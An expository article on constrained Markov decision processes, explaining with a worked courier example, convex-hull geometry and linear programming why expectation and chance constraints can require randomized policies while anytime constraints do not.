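# Why expectation and chance constraints in Markov decision processes call for randomized policies

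## Markov decision processes, policies and three kinds of constraint

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step the decision-maker, called the agent, observes a state and picks an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and now underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, and much of automated planning. In the basic version, the agent aims only to collect as much reward as possible on average. A constrained MDP adds a second quantity, cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. Researchers have defined this limit in several ways, and under some of these definitions the best plan has to choose some actions at random.

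### A model with a separate cost

Subtracting cost from reward requires the planner to decide in advance how much reward one unit of cost is worth. Often nobody knows that figure, even when the limit on cost is clear. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station using less energy than its battery holds. According to the review, recent work on safe reinforcement learning mostly keeps the cost function separate from the reward.

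*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) uses a model in which a run lasts a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. There are finitely many states, each with finitely many actions. If the agent takes action a in state s at step h, it receives a reward with mean r_h(s, a) and incurs a cost c_h whose distribution depends on h, s and a. The process then moves to state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). The subscript h means that rewards, costs and transitions may change from one step to the next.

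A small example illustrates most of what follows. A courier makes two trips. On each trip it takes either the slow road, with reward 4 and cost 0, or the fast road, with reward 10 and a cost that is 2 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The costs of two fast trips are independent, and the courier sees the first trip's cost before starting the second. In the notation above, H = 2, there is one state, and the actions are slow and fast.

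### Policies

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the history up to step h (all past states, actions and costs, plus the current state) and returns a probability for each available action. Two restrictions on this general form are common.

A deterministic policy assigns a single action to each history. A randomized policy, which many papers call "stochastic", gives positive probability to more than one action after at least one history. Either kind can be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and step number, or history-dependent, meaning that it may also use what happened earlier.

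The courier can combine these properties freely. "Fast on the first trip, slow on the second" is deterministic and Markov, since a Markov policy may depend on the step number. "Toss a fair coin before each trip and take the fast road on heads" is Markov and randomized. "Take the fast road first, then take it again only if the first trip cost nothing" is deterministic but history-dependent, because the courier's single state does not record the first cost. We call this last rule the cautious policy.

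The cautious policy becomes Markov if the modeller adds the cost spent so far to the state, which gives an augmented state. This matters when comparing papers, because they define a policy differently. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a function of the state alone, so its definition includes the cautious policy only if the state is augmented. McMahan's definition includes it even without the augmented state.

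There are also two ways to randomize. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025), which calls policies "strategies", distinguishes behavioural strategies from mixed ones. A behavioural strategy draws an action at each step, with probabilities that may depend on the history. A mixed strategy, or mixture, draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it to the end. In an MDP, either kind can reproduce the other, a result known as Kuhn's theorem.

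For example, instead of tossing a coin before each trip, the courier could draw one of the four schedules slow-slow, slow-fast, fast-slow and fast-fast at the start, each with probability 1/4. Every sequence of roads and costs then has the same probability as before, so the average reward stays at 14 and the average cost at 1. The conversion is easy here because the run is short. Main and Randour point out that if the process goes on forever, replacing a coin toss at every step requires a draw over uncountably many deterministic policies.

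### Why an unconstrained planner needs no coin

The value of a policy, V(π), is the average total reward it earns, E[r₁ + … + r_H]. When the only goal is to maximize value, randomizing never helps. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the standard result that some deterministic Markov policy is optimal when the horizon is finite, under regularity conditions that hold for finite sets of states and actions. A policy can achieve this by choosing a best action in each state.

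To find the best actions, a planner works backwards from the end. Let V*_h(s) be the most reward the agent can expect from step h onward if it stands in state s, and set V*_{H+1}(s) = 0, because nothing remains to earn after the last step. Then, for h = H, H − 1 and so on down to 1,

V*_h(s) = max over a of [ r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) · V*_{h+1}(s′) ].

The bracket gives each action a score. An agent that picks its action at random earns a weighted average of these scores, which cannot exceed the largest score and equals it only when the agent randomizes among actions tied for best. The agent also gains nothing from using the history, because the scores depend only on the current state and the step.

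On the courier's second trip, the fast road scores 10 and the slow road scores 4. Adding the best second-trip score to each first-trip score gives 10 + 10 = 20 for taking the fast road first and 4 + 10 = 14 for taking the slow road first. The best unconstrained policy is therefore to take the fast road on both trips, with value 20. Main and Randour note that policies without memory or randomness suffice for many classical problems with one objective, including discounted reward, but that problems with several objectives may require both memory and randomness.

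### The constraints in formulas

Let B be the budget, the number with which a constraint compares the cost. A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, and the planner seeks the feasible policy with the highest value. A constraint can limit the average cost, limit the probability that the cost exceeds B, or require that the cost never exceed B. The last kind has two versions, so there are four formulas. E and P denote expectation and probability under the policy in question.

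| Constraint | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ B | The total cost, averaged over many runs, stays within the budget |
| Chance | P[c₁ + … + c_H > B] ≤ δ | At most a share δ of runs end over budget |
| Almost-sure | P[c₁ + … + c_H ≤ B] = 1 | With probability one, a run ends within budget |
| Anytime | P[c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B for every t from 1 to H] = 1 | With probability one, the running total never exceeds the budget at any step |

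An expectation constraint limits only the average cost across runs, so a single run can exceed the budget by any amount if other runs make up for it. A policy that costs 200 once in a hundred runs and nothing otherwise has the same average cost, 2, as one that costs 2 every time. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this to build an example in which a policy meets its average budget while the amount by which bad runs exceed it grows without bound.

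A chance constraint limits how often runs exceed the budget, but not by how much. Once a run is over budget, further cost in that run does not affect whether the policy is feasible. Wachi and colleagues write chance constraints slightly differently, as a cap on the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. This fits the form in the table, with a cost of 1 for each visit to an unsafe state and a budget of 0.

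The almost-sure constraint is the chance constraint with δ = 0. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, writes it as a worst-case constraint, requiring that the largest total cost over all histories that can occur under the policy be at most B. The expectation constraint limits the average total cost, which cannot exceed this maximum. A policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint therefore also satisfies the expectation constraint with the same budget, and it satisfies the chance constraint at every level δ. However, a policy can satisfy the expectation constraint, or the chance constraint with δ > 0, and still violate the almost-sure constraint.

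One application may need several of these kinds of constraint at once. The conference summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vehicle with an anytime constraint on fuel, so that it reaches its destination, an expectation constraint on carbon dioxide, and a chance constraint on wear and tear. These choices make sense because the harm from emissions depends roughly on their total over many journeys, which an average captures, whereas running out of fuel even once ends the journey.

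### Where almost-sure and anytime constraints part ways

If costs can never be negative, the almost-sure and anytime constraints rule out the same policies. Wachi and colleagues prove this by tracking the remaining budget, which, ignoring the discounting they allow, starts at B and falls by c_h at step h. Since no c_h is negative, the remaining budget never rises, so if it is non-negative at the end, it was non-negative throughout. They call the sign of the costs an important assumption for their analysis. With negative costs, the remaining budget could drop below zero and recover by the end, which would satisfy the almost-sure constraint but violate the anytime one.

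Refuelling shows how the almost-sure and anytime constraints differ. McMahan and Zhu treat the fuel a road consumes as its cost, the tank's capacity as the budget, and a stop at a filling station as a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 2 units and starts full. The first leg of a route burns 3 units, and a station at the end of that leg puts 2 back. The final total is 3 − 2 = 1, which is within the budget, so the route satisfies the almost-sure constraint. It violates the anytime constraint because the running total reaches 3 after the first leg, and a real car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

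Which version is right depends on the problem. For example, a department that must balance its books by the end of the year but can borrow in the meantime has an almost-sure constraint. McMahan and Zhu also show that almost-sure constraints are a special case of a more general anytime framework in which each step has its own limit. The limits before the last step are set too loose to breach, and the last step's limit is the real budget.

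Negative costs cause a further complication for chance constraints. McMahan's 2025 paper defines an anytime chance constraint by requiring, separately for each step t, that the running total exceed B with probability at most δ. If one run in ten goes over budget at step 1 and then refuels, and a different one in ten does so at step 2, each step satisfies the constraint at δ = 0.1, yet a fifth of all runs exceed the budget at some point. A planner who wants to cap the share of runs that ever exceed it needs a stronger condition, which requires the probability of exceeding B at one or more steps to be at most δ. The two conditions are equivalent when the budget must hold with probability one, because a finite union of events with probability zero also has probability zero.

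The courier's costs are 0 and 2, never negative, so for the courier the almost-sure and anytime constraints are the same.

### The courier's choices

The budget on the courier's total cost is 2. For each of four policies, the table gives the value, the expected total cost, and the probability that the total cost exceeds 2.

| Policy | Value | Expected cost | Probability that total cost exceeds 2 |
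|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast once | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious (fast first, fast again only if the first cost was 0) | 17 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Always fast | 20 | 2 | 0.25 |

In the cautious row, the first trip earns 10, and the second earns 10 if the first cost was 0 and 4 if it was 2. The second trip therefore earns 7 on average, and the expected total reward is 17. The first trip costs 1 on average. The courier takes the fast road again in half of the runs, and the second trip costs 1 on average in those runs, so the expected total cost is 1.5. The total cost cannot reach 4, because the courier takes the fast road again only if the first trip cost 0. Under always fast, the total cost reaches 4 if both trips cost 2, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

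The courier has six deterministic policies. "Fast once" covers two of them, since the fast trip can come first or second with the same figures. The table omits only the policy that reverses the cautious rule, taking the fast road again only if the first trip did cost 2. This policy has the same value and expected cost as the cautious policy, 17 and 1.5, but its total cost exceeds 2 in a quarter of runs, so with the budget at 2 it has no advantage over the cautious policy. The table therefore covers every deterministic policy the planner needs to consider.

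It also shows how much a policy can gain from memory. A Markov policy cannot react to the first cost, so to rule out a total of 4 it must take the slow road for certain on at least one of the trips. Its value is then at most 14, whereas the cautious policy gets 17 under the same guarantee. McMahan and Zhu prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, which also has one state, two actions and two steps, the first step uses up the whole budget with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does, and the second step offers a large reward x at a cost of the whole budget. An agent that knows the first cost can take the reward whenever the budget is unspent, earning x/2 on average, while one that ignores the first cost must always decline and earns 0.

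Three planners must each pick a row from the table. The first must never let the total cost exceed 2. The second may let it exceed 2 in up to 10% of runs. The third must only keep the average cost at or below 1.75. All three choose the cautious policy, which has a value of 17, although the second uses none of its 10% allowance and the third's average cost is 0.25 below its limit. Under which of these constraints is the best policy not in the table?

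## How to tell whether a constraint will force randomization

Under the expectation and chance constraints, the best policy is not in the table. A planner who must keep the average cost at or below 1.75 can toss a fair coin before setting out, then follow the cautious policy on heads and always fast on tails. The average cost is (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75 and the value is (17 + 20)/2 = 18.5. A planner who may go over budget in 10% of runs can follow always fast with probability 0.4 and the cautious policy otherwise. The total cost then exceeds 2 in 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of runs, and the value is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 17 = 18.2. Both mixtures have a higher value than the cautious policy's 17. A planner who must never exceed the budget cannot improve on the cautious policy by randomizing.

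### Policies as points

Plot each deterministic policy π as a point, with its expected cost C(π) on the horizontal axis and its value V(π) on the vertical axis. A mixture that follows π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise has

expected cost p·C(π₁) + (1 − p)·C(π₂) and value p·V(π₁) + (1 − p)·V(π₂),

so its point lies on the straight segment between the two. Mixtures of three policies fill a triangle. Mixtures of all the deterministic policies fill the convex hull of their points, which is the smallest region that contains the points and also contains the segment between any two of its own members.

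Randomized policies cannot reach anything outside the hull. By Kuhn's theorem, a mixture can reproduce any of them. If the horizon is finite and there are finitely many states, actions and possible costs, the mixture draws from finitely many deterministic policies. Averaging over the draw, as Xu and Mannor do in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, gives

V(randomized policy) = Σ_π P[the draw produces π] · V(π),

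where the sum runs over the deterministic policies. The same equation holds for the expected cost, with the same weights. Every randomized policy is therefore a weighted average of deterministic points.

A planner who maximizes only value picks the highest point of the hull. The hull is a polygon, and a linear function on a polygon reaches its maximum at a corner. A corner is never an average of other points in the polygon, so it must be one of the original deterministic points. This is the geometric version of the earlier result that an unconstrained planner does not need to randomize. The same argument covers a planner who maximizes V(π) − λ·C(π), where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the reward deducted per unit of cost. This function is also linear, so penalizing cost never forces a planner to randomize, whatever the value of λ.

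A budget of B removes every point to the right of the vertical line at cost B. If that line runs through the hull, it creates new corners where it crosses the hull's edges. Each new corner lies on an edge between two deterministic policies, and usually no deterministic policy has exactly that cost and value. When value is still rising with cost at B, the upper new corner is the best remaining point, and the planner reaches it by mixing the two policies at the ends of its edge.

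For the courier's expected cost, the hull is unusually thin. Each fast trip adds 6 to the value and 1 to the cost on average, whatever happened before it, so every policy lies on the line

value = 8 + 6 × expected cost.

The hull is the segment from the always-slow policy at (0, 8) to the always-fast policy at (2, 20). At a budget of 1.75, the segment reaches a value of 18.5, which no policy within the budget can exceed. None of the courier's deterministic policies lies at that point.

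### Chance constraints and the two paths

The same picture works for a chance constraint. Give each run a second cost Z, equal to 1 if the run's total cost exceeds the budget and 0 if it does not. Then

E[Z] = 1 · P[total cost > B] + 0 · P[total cost ≤ B] = P[total cost > B],

so the chance constraint is the expectation constraint E[Z] ≤ δ. The planner can put this probability, the risk, on the horizontal axis and repeat the argument word for word. Z depends on the total for the whole run, which means that an algorithm planning step by step has to work with an augmented state. The geometry does not need one, because it averages over complete runs.

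With risk on the horizontal axis, the courier's hull has an interior. Its corners are always slow (0, 8), the cautious policy (0, 17), always fast (0.25, 20) and the reverse of the cautious policy (0.25, 17). Fast once lies on the left edge, at (0, 14). A limit of δ = 0.1 crosses the upper edge two fifths of the way from the cautious policy to always fast, at a height of 17 + 0.4 × 3 = 18.2.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives an even smaller example. A planner must minimize the expected cost of reaching a goal while keeping the chance of failure to at most 1%. Path A has an expected cost of 20 and fails 0.5% of the time. Path B has an expected cost of 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. If the planner has to commit to one path, it must be A, because B breaks the limit. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the expected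 cost to 15 and meets the limit, with a failure rate of exactly 1%.

A planner may also need to randomize to meet its requirements at all. Main and Randour describe a commuter who can cycle to work or wait for a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with probability above 90%, and in fewer than 27 time units on average. No deterministic strategy achieves both, but the commuter can do so by choosing at random, before leaving, whether to keep trying the train or to try it twice and then cycle.

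### What the coin is worth

The gain from randomizing can be calculated exactly. Suppose that instead of facing a hard limit, the planner choosing between paths A and B pays a price λ for each percentage point of risk above 1% and receives the same amount for each point below it. Path A then costs 20 − 0.5λ and path B costs 10 + 0.5λ. The planner never pays a net charge for a plan that meets the 1% limit, so the plan's true cost is at least its adjusted cost, which is at least the lower of these two path costs. Each price therefore gives a lower bound on the true cost of such a plan. The bound is highest at λ = 10, where both paths cost 15.

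That best bound is the dual value of the problem. The best single path has a cost of 20, so the deterministic problem has a duality gap of 20 − 15 = 5. Randomizing with the coin lowers the cost by the same amount. Ono and colleagues prove that the duality gap always equals the saving from randomizing, under the mild condition that some mixture in the relative interior of the hull satisfies the constraints. Randomizing does not change the bound, because for a fixed Lagrange multiplier the adjusted cost of a mixture is a weighted average of the adjusted costs of its members. Some mixture attains the bound because the hull is convex, whereas the best deterministic policy may have a higher cost. If there are only finitely many deterministic policies, the problem over mixtures is a linear program, and the result requires only that at least one mixture is feasible.

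For the courier with a 10% allowance, the critical price is (20 − 17)/0.25 = 12 units of reward per unit of probability. At that price, the cautious policy and always fast both have an adjusted value of 18.2, and the gap is 18.2 − 17 = 1.2. A lower price makes always fast optimal for the adjusted objective, which breaks the limit, and a higher price makes the cautious policy optimal, which leaves the allowance unused. Because the two policies tie at 12, the price alone does not determine the probability of choosing always fast. Solving 0.25p = 0.1, which comes from the limit, gives that probability as 0.4.

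Ono and colleagues note that this result looks odd from the standpoint of game theory. Players randomize in rock-paper-scissors because an opponent would exploit a predictable choice. Randomizing gains nothing against an opponent that does not react, and nature does not react to the planner. They explain that the objective and the constraint act like two opposing players inside the controller. In the calculation above, the second player is whoever sets the penalty attached to the constraint.

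How often randomization helps in practice depends on how many deterministic policies there are and where their cost and risk values lie. Ono and colleagues prove that mixing can help only if the set of deterministic points is not convex. A finite MDP almost always meets this condition, since a finite set of two or more distinct points is never convex. In continuous control, deterministic plans can cover much of the region that mixtures can reach, because a vehicle can trade cost for risk smoothly by steering a little wider around an obstacle. Ono and colleagues solved 200 such path-planning problems, each with four randomly placed square obstacles. The best mixture had the same cost as the best single plan in 163 of them and a strictly lower cost in the other 37, often by a marginal amount.

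Randomization reduces cost more when the choice is all or nothing. In another test, a vehicle with a 1% risk limit could go through a narrow passage, with cost 3.692 and risk 2.78%, or go around, with cost 4.175 and risk 0.21%. Taking the passage with probability 0.306 gave an expected cost of 4.027. The cost of the best deterministic plan is 4.175 in the paper's text but 4.105 in a caption, so the saving is between 2% and 4%.

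A third test used a finite grid of 100 by 100 cells and a 2% risk limit. The expected path length fell from 130.8 with the deterministic policy to 104.2 with the randomized one. The true gain may be smaller, because the team also searched over risk penalties to find the deterministic policy, and such a search finds only policies on the hull's boundary. A deterministic policy inside the hull, with a risk between 0.64% and 2%, might have an expected path length below 130.8.

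### Why a constraint that must always hold is different

An anytime constraint can also be written as a limit on risk. Let Z be 1 if the running total exceeds the budget at any step and 0 otherwise. The constraint is then E[Z] = 0, which puts the vertical line at risk 0. Since risk cannot be negative, the line touches the hull without cutting through it. The points it touches form a face of the hull, either an edge or a single corner, and the corners of a face are also corners of the hull. No new corner appears, so the best point on the face is deterministic. For the courier, the face is the left edge from (0, 8) to (0, 17), with the cautious policy at the top. Any limit between 0 and 0.25 moves the line into the hull's interior and creates a new corner.

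McMahan and Zhu prove the same result directly, without geometry, in what they call a derandomization lemma. For any randomized policy π, there is a deterministic policy π′ whose largest possible running total is no higher than π's and whose value is at least as high. The proof constructs π′ from π. Let V^π_h(τ) be the average reward that π collects from step h onward after the history τ. After each history τ ending in state s, look only at the actions to which π gives positive probability, and let π′ take one with the highest score

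r_h(s, a) + E[V^π_{h+1}(τ, a, c, s′)],

where the expectation is over the cost c and the next state s′.

The policy π′ is feasible because every history that can occur under π′ can also occur under π. This follows by induction on the steps. Both policies begin in the same state. If a history up to step h can occur under both, π′ extends it with an action that π also takes with positive probability, and the environment then produces costs and next states with the same probabilities under either policy. So if π does not exceed the budget in any history, neither does π′.

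We compare the values by working backward from the last step, after which both policies have zero remaining value. If π′ has at least as high a value as π from step h + 1 onward after every history, then the same holds from step h onward. This is because π′ takes the highest-scoring of π's actions at step h, while π's value is a weighted average of those actions' scores. Repeating this argument back to step 1 gives V(π′) ≥ V(π).

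A courier tosses a fair coin to choose the first road and tosses again for the second, but takes the slow road without tossing if the first trip cost 2. This policy stays within the budget and has a value of 13.25. On the first trip, the fast road scores 10 + (7 + 4)/2 = 15.5 and the slow road scores 4 + 7 = 11, so π′ starts with the fast road. If that trip costs nothing, π′ takes the fast road again, because it scores 10 and the slow road scores 4. If it costs 2, π′ takes the slow road, the only one the original policy allows. This makes π′ the cautious policy, which has a value of 17.

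The value half of the proof holds under any constraint, but the feasibility half works only because an anytime constraint applies to each history separately, so removing histories cannot break it. An expectation constraint applies to an average, and removing histories makes the remaining ones more probable, which can raise that average. The policy worth 18.5 under the average budget of 1.75 has an equivalent that randomizes during the run. It takes the fast road first, takes it again if the first trip cost nothing, and tosses a fair coin to choose the second road if the first trip cost 2. Keeping the better branch of that toss turns the policy into always fast, whose expected cost of 2 is over budget. Keeping the other branch gives the cautious policy, which is within budget but worth only 17. Removing randomization from the chance-constrained policy causes the same problem. After a first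 cost of 2, that policy takes the fast road with probability 0.4, and always taking it then would raise the risk from 10% to 25%.

McMahan and Zhu describe the lemma as a significant advantage over expectation and chance constraints, "which typically require stochastic policies". The qualifier "typically" is needed because there are exceptions, which the last part of this section lists.

### How many policies to mix

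With K expectation or chance constraints, a mixture of K + 1 deterministic policies is always enough, so one constraint requires at most two. The usual justification is Carathéodory's theorem, by which any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. But each policy is a point in K + 1 dimensions, one for each constrained average and one for value, so the theorem alone shows only that K + 2 policies are enough, or three for one constraint.

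The optimum needs one fewer because it lies on the boundary of the hull. If it lay in the interior, the planner could raise the value while keeping all the constrained averages the same. Every boundary point of a convex set has a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface through that point with the whole set on one side. The policies in the optimal mixture average to a point on this surface, and none of them lies beyond it, so if any lay behind it, the average would too. They therefore all lie on the surface, which has K dimensions, and Carathéodory's theorem applied within it shows that K + 1 of them are enough.

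Ono and colleagues state the bound of K + 1 correctly but skip this step in their printed proof. They claim that mixtures of K + 1 policies fill the entire hull, citing Carathéodory's theorem. The courier example shows that this is false. Here K = 1, and some randomized policy has risk 0.125 and value 16 because that point is inside the hull. A mixture of two deterministic policies with that risk must combine one of risk 0 and one of risk 0.25 in equal shares, which gives a value of 12.5, 14, 15.5, 17 or 18.5, so reaching 16 takes at least three policies. The theorem still holds because it concerns policies that maximize value, and a value of 18.5 is available at the same risk.

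Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove the K + 1 bound in a more general setting, where the state and action spaces may be continuous and the process may run for an unlimited time before it stops. They work with occupancy measures, which record the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Expected total costs are linear in these numbers, so the hull argument still applies. They show that every finite corner of the set of occupancy measures comes from a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Under mild conditions, a mixture of at most K + 1 such policies solves the constrained problem. The result requires non-negative costs and assumes that policies with infinite occupancy measures are not optimal. They credit Feinberg and Rothblum with an earlier version for a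 class of processes that includes discounted ones.

Anytime constraints do not increase the number of deterministic policies that a planner may need to mix. A randomized policy satisfies an anytime constraint only if every deterministic policy in its mixture does, so the planner can first discard the policies that violate it and then apply the bound to the remaining constraints. The vehicle with an anytime constraint on fuel, an expectation constraint on carbon dioxide and a chance constraint on wear therefore needs at most three policies.

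### Processes without a last step

If a process never ends, there can be infinitely many deterministic policies, so the hull argument can no longer rely on a finite sum. Main and Randour prove that the achievable points are still exactly the convex hull of the deterministic ones, and that every corner is still deterministic, whenever every payoff has a finite expectation under every strategy. This condition covers discounted sums, average rewards and the probability of any event. Their general bound for d payoffs is d + 1 strategies. One objective and K constraints make K + 1 payoffs, so the bound is K + 2. They also prove that two strategies are enough for boundary points in two dimensions if the set of deterministic points is closed and bounded.

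The hull may no longer be a polygon. In one of their examples, an agent collects two discounted payoffs with different discount factors and chooses how many rounds to wait before switching from one source of reward to the other. Waiting r rounds gives the pair

(1 + 3^r/4^(r−1), 2 − 1/2^(r−1)).

Waiting one round gives (4, 1), waiting two gives (3.25, 1.5), and each further round adds another corner, so the hull has infinitely many. A constraint still has the same effect. If the second payoff must average at least 1.25, the best deterministic choice is to wait two rounds, which gives a first payoff of 3.25. An equal mixture of one round and two rounds meets the requirement exactly and raises the first payoff to 3.625.

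Main and Randour also extend the result about faces to ranked goals, where an agent improves the second goal only if this doesn't worsen the first. They prove that for any randomized strategy there is a deterministic one at least as good under this ranking, again assuming finite expectations. Suppose the first goal is to stay within the budget and the second is to maximize reward. Then for any randomized strategy that never exceeds the budget, there is a deterministic one that also never exceeds it and earns at least as much reward, even in a process without a last step. The state must record the costs, because their strategies depend only on states and actions.

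The condition that expectations be finite is necessary. In the paper's counterexample, an agent earns 1 for each step it waits and must eventually leave to reach a target. A deterministic agent that reaches the target leaves after some fixed number of steps, so its reward is finite. A randomized agent can instead leave after 2^r steps with probability 1/2^(r+1), for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It reaches the target with probability one, and each value of r contributes 2^r/2^(r+1) = 1/2 to its expected reward, so the expected reward is infinite. Only a randomized strategy can combine infinite expected reward with certain arrival at the target, so randomization can be necessary even when a requirement must hold with probability one.

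### When a deterministic policy is enough

Apart from anytime and almost-sure constraints, there are five situations in which a planner can do without randomization.

- The budget does not bind. If the best unconstrained policy already satisfies the constraint, the planner can simply use it. For the courier this happens when the expected cost may be 2 or more, or when the allowed risk is 25% or more.

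- The budget equals the cost of a deterministic policy on the upper boundary of the hull. With a failure limit of exactly 0.5%, path A is optimal and no coin improves on it. This case is fragile: at a limit of 0.51%, the best plan takes path B one time in a hundred. The saving is also small, however, since the expected cost falls only from 20 to 19.9, and a planner might reasonably ignore it.

- The probability is the objective and there is no other constraint. Xu and Mannor study an agent that maximizes the probability of reaching a target total reward, much as a driver on the way to the airport cares more about catching the plane than about the average travel time. By the weighted sum given earlier, a randomized policy's probability of success is an average of deterministic ones, so at least one deterministic policy does as well. Memory can still help. In their example, an agent that reacts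 to its first reward succeeds with probability 0.75, while one that always takes the same second action succeeds with probability 0.5. If the planner adds a minimum expected reward, or makes the probability the constraint and reward the objective, the optimum may be randomized again.

- The environment's own noise can serve as the coin. Suppose the courier's expected cost must be at most 1.5. A courier who ignores the first trip's cost would have to randomize, for instance by tossing a fair coin between fast once and always fast, which gives a value of 17. The cautious policy also gives 17, with no coin, because the first trip's cost is itself a fair coin toss. At a budget of 1.75 this no longer works, because the courier's two trips offer no event of the right probability to react to. A longer run with more random events gives a deterministic policy more to react to, and often leaves smaller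 gaps between the available costs.

- The transitions are atomless, which means that no single state ever has positive probability of coming next. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, show that if this holds for the starting state as well, a deterministic policy depending only on the current state is optimal for a discounted problem with expectation constraints, under standard continuity and integrability conditions. They rely on a theorem by Feinberg and Piunovskiy that, for any policy in such a process, some deterministic policy has exactly the same expected totals. Intuitively, a continuous state contains endless fine detail, and a policy can use that detail as its source of randomness, for example by treating two almost identical positions differently. A planner that rounds the state to a finite grid loses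 this detail, and may need an explicit coin again.

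## Computing a policy under an expectation constraint

The courier has only six deterministic policies, so we can plot them all, but usually there are far too many. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2^100 deterministic Markov policies, because the planner picks one of two actions in each state at each step. A linear program finds the best policy under an expectation constraint with only 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 variables, and standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time.

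### From action probabilities to visit probabilities

The obvious variables would be the probabilities of each action, but the expected cost is not linear in them. Suppose the courier takes the fast road with probability p on the first trip. On the second trip it does so with probability q₀ if the first cost nothing and q₂ if the first cost 2. A fast trip costs 1 on average, and the first trip costs 2 with probability p/2, so the expected total cost is

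p + (1 − p/2)·q₀ + (p/2)·q₂.

This formula multiplies p by q₀ and by q₂. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, face the same difficulty when they limit the probability of being in each state. Computing those probabilities requires multiplying one matrix for each earlier step, which makes the constraints non-convex in the action probabilities. Working backwards from the last step also fails, because it chooses the action in each state separately, while the constraints link those choices.

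The linear program avoids the products by using as its variables x_h(s, a), the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. This is also the expected number of times the agent does so at that step. Together, these values are called the policy's occupancy measure. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) describes this program and credits it to Altman.

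The flow equations make sure that the numbers describe a real process. If the run starts in state s with probability μ(s), then

Σ_a x_1(s, a) = μ(s) for every state s,

and for every later step,

Σ_a x_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_s Σ_a x_h(s, a) · P_h(s′ | s, a) for every state s′.

The left side is the probability of being in s′ at step h + 1, and the right side adds up all the ways of getting there. No variable may be negative. Writing c̄_h(s, a) for the mean cost of an action, the budget adds one row,

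Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a x_h(s, a) · c̄_h(s, a) ≤ B,

and each further expectation constraint adds another row of the same form. The objective is to maximize Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a x_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a), the expected total reward.

The planner then reads the policy off the solution by dividing:

π_h(a | s) = x_h(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x_h(s, a′).

In a state that the policy never reaches at step h, the denominator is zero and any action will do.

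The division also shows why the planner can ignore history. Take any policy, however much it remembers, compute its occupancy measure and read off a Markov policy. Both start in the same states with the same probabilities. If they visit each state equally often at step h, the Markov policy takes each action there equally often too, by construction, and the flow equations then give the same visits at step h + 1. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay on whether one reward function can express every goal, gives this argument for discounted rewards. There, a single set of variables x(s, a) replaces the separate sets for each step. With discount factor γ, the flow equations become

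Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} Σ_{a′} x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′),

where x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of visits multiplied by 1 − γ.

Now give the courier an expected-cost budget of 1.2. Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities of taking the fast road on each trip, and s₁ and s₂ the probabilities of taking the slow one. There is only one state, so the flow equations reduce to s₁ + f₁ = 1 and s₂ + f₂ = 1. The cost row is f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1.2, and the objective is

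4s₁ + 10f₁ + 4s₂ + 10f₂ = 8 + 6(f₁ + f₂).

The best value is 8 + 6 × 1.2 = 15.2. One policy that reaches it takes the fast road on the first trip and again on the second with probability 0.2 (f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0.2). The best deterministic policy within this budget takes the fast road once and has value 14, since the cautious policy exceeds the budget by using 1.5 on average.

Under an expectation constraint, the best action probabilities in one state can depend on how often runs start in other states, so the starting probabilities μ(s) matter more than in an unconstrained problem, where one policy can be optimal for every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, and a discount factor of zero, so that only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both the objective and a second reward, whose average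 over runs must be at least 0. An agent that starts on the left can stay, earning 0 on both, or move right, earning 1 on the objective and −1 on the second reward. If three quarters of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in a third of those, because the second reward from the runs that start on the right exactly offsets the loss. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay there.

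### Why K constraints add at most K randomizations

With S states, H steps and K expectation constraints, the program has S·H flow equations and K cost rows. If the program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set. At a corner, the number of nonzero variables is at most the number of equations, counting each cost row that holds exactly as an equation. If there were more, the planner could shift the nonzero variables slightly in some direction, or equally far in the opposite direction, without breaking any equation. The point would then lie midway between two other feasible points, so it could not be a corner.

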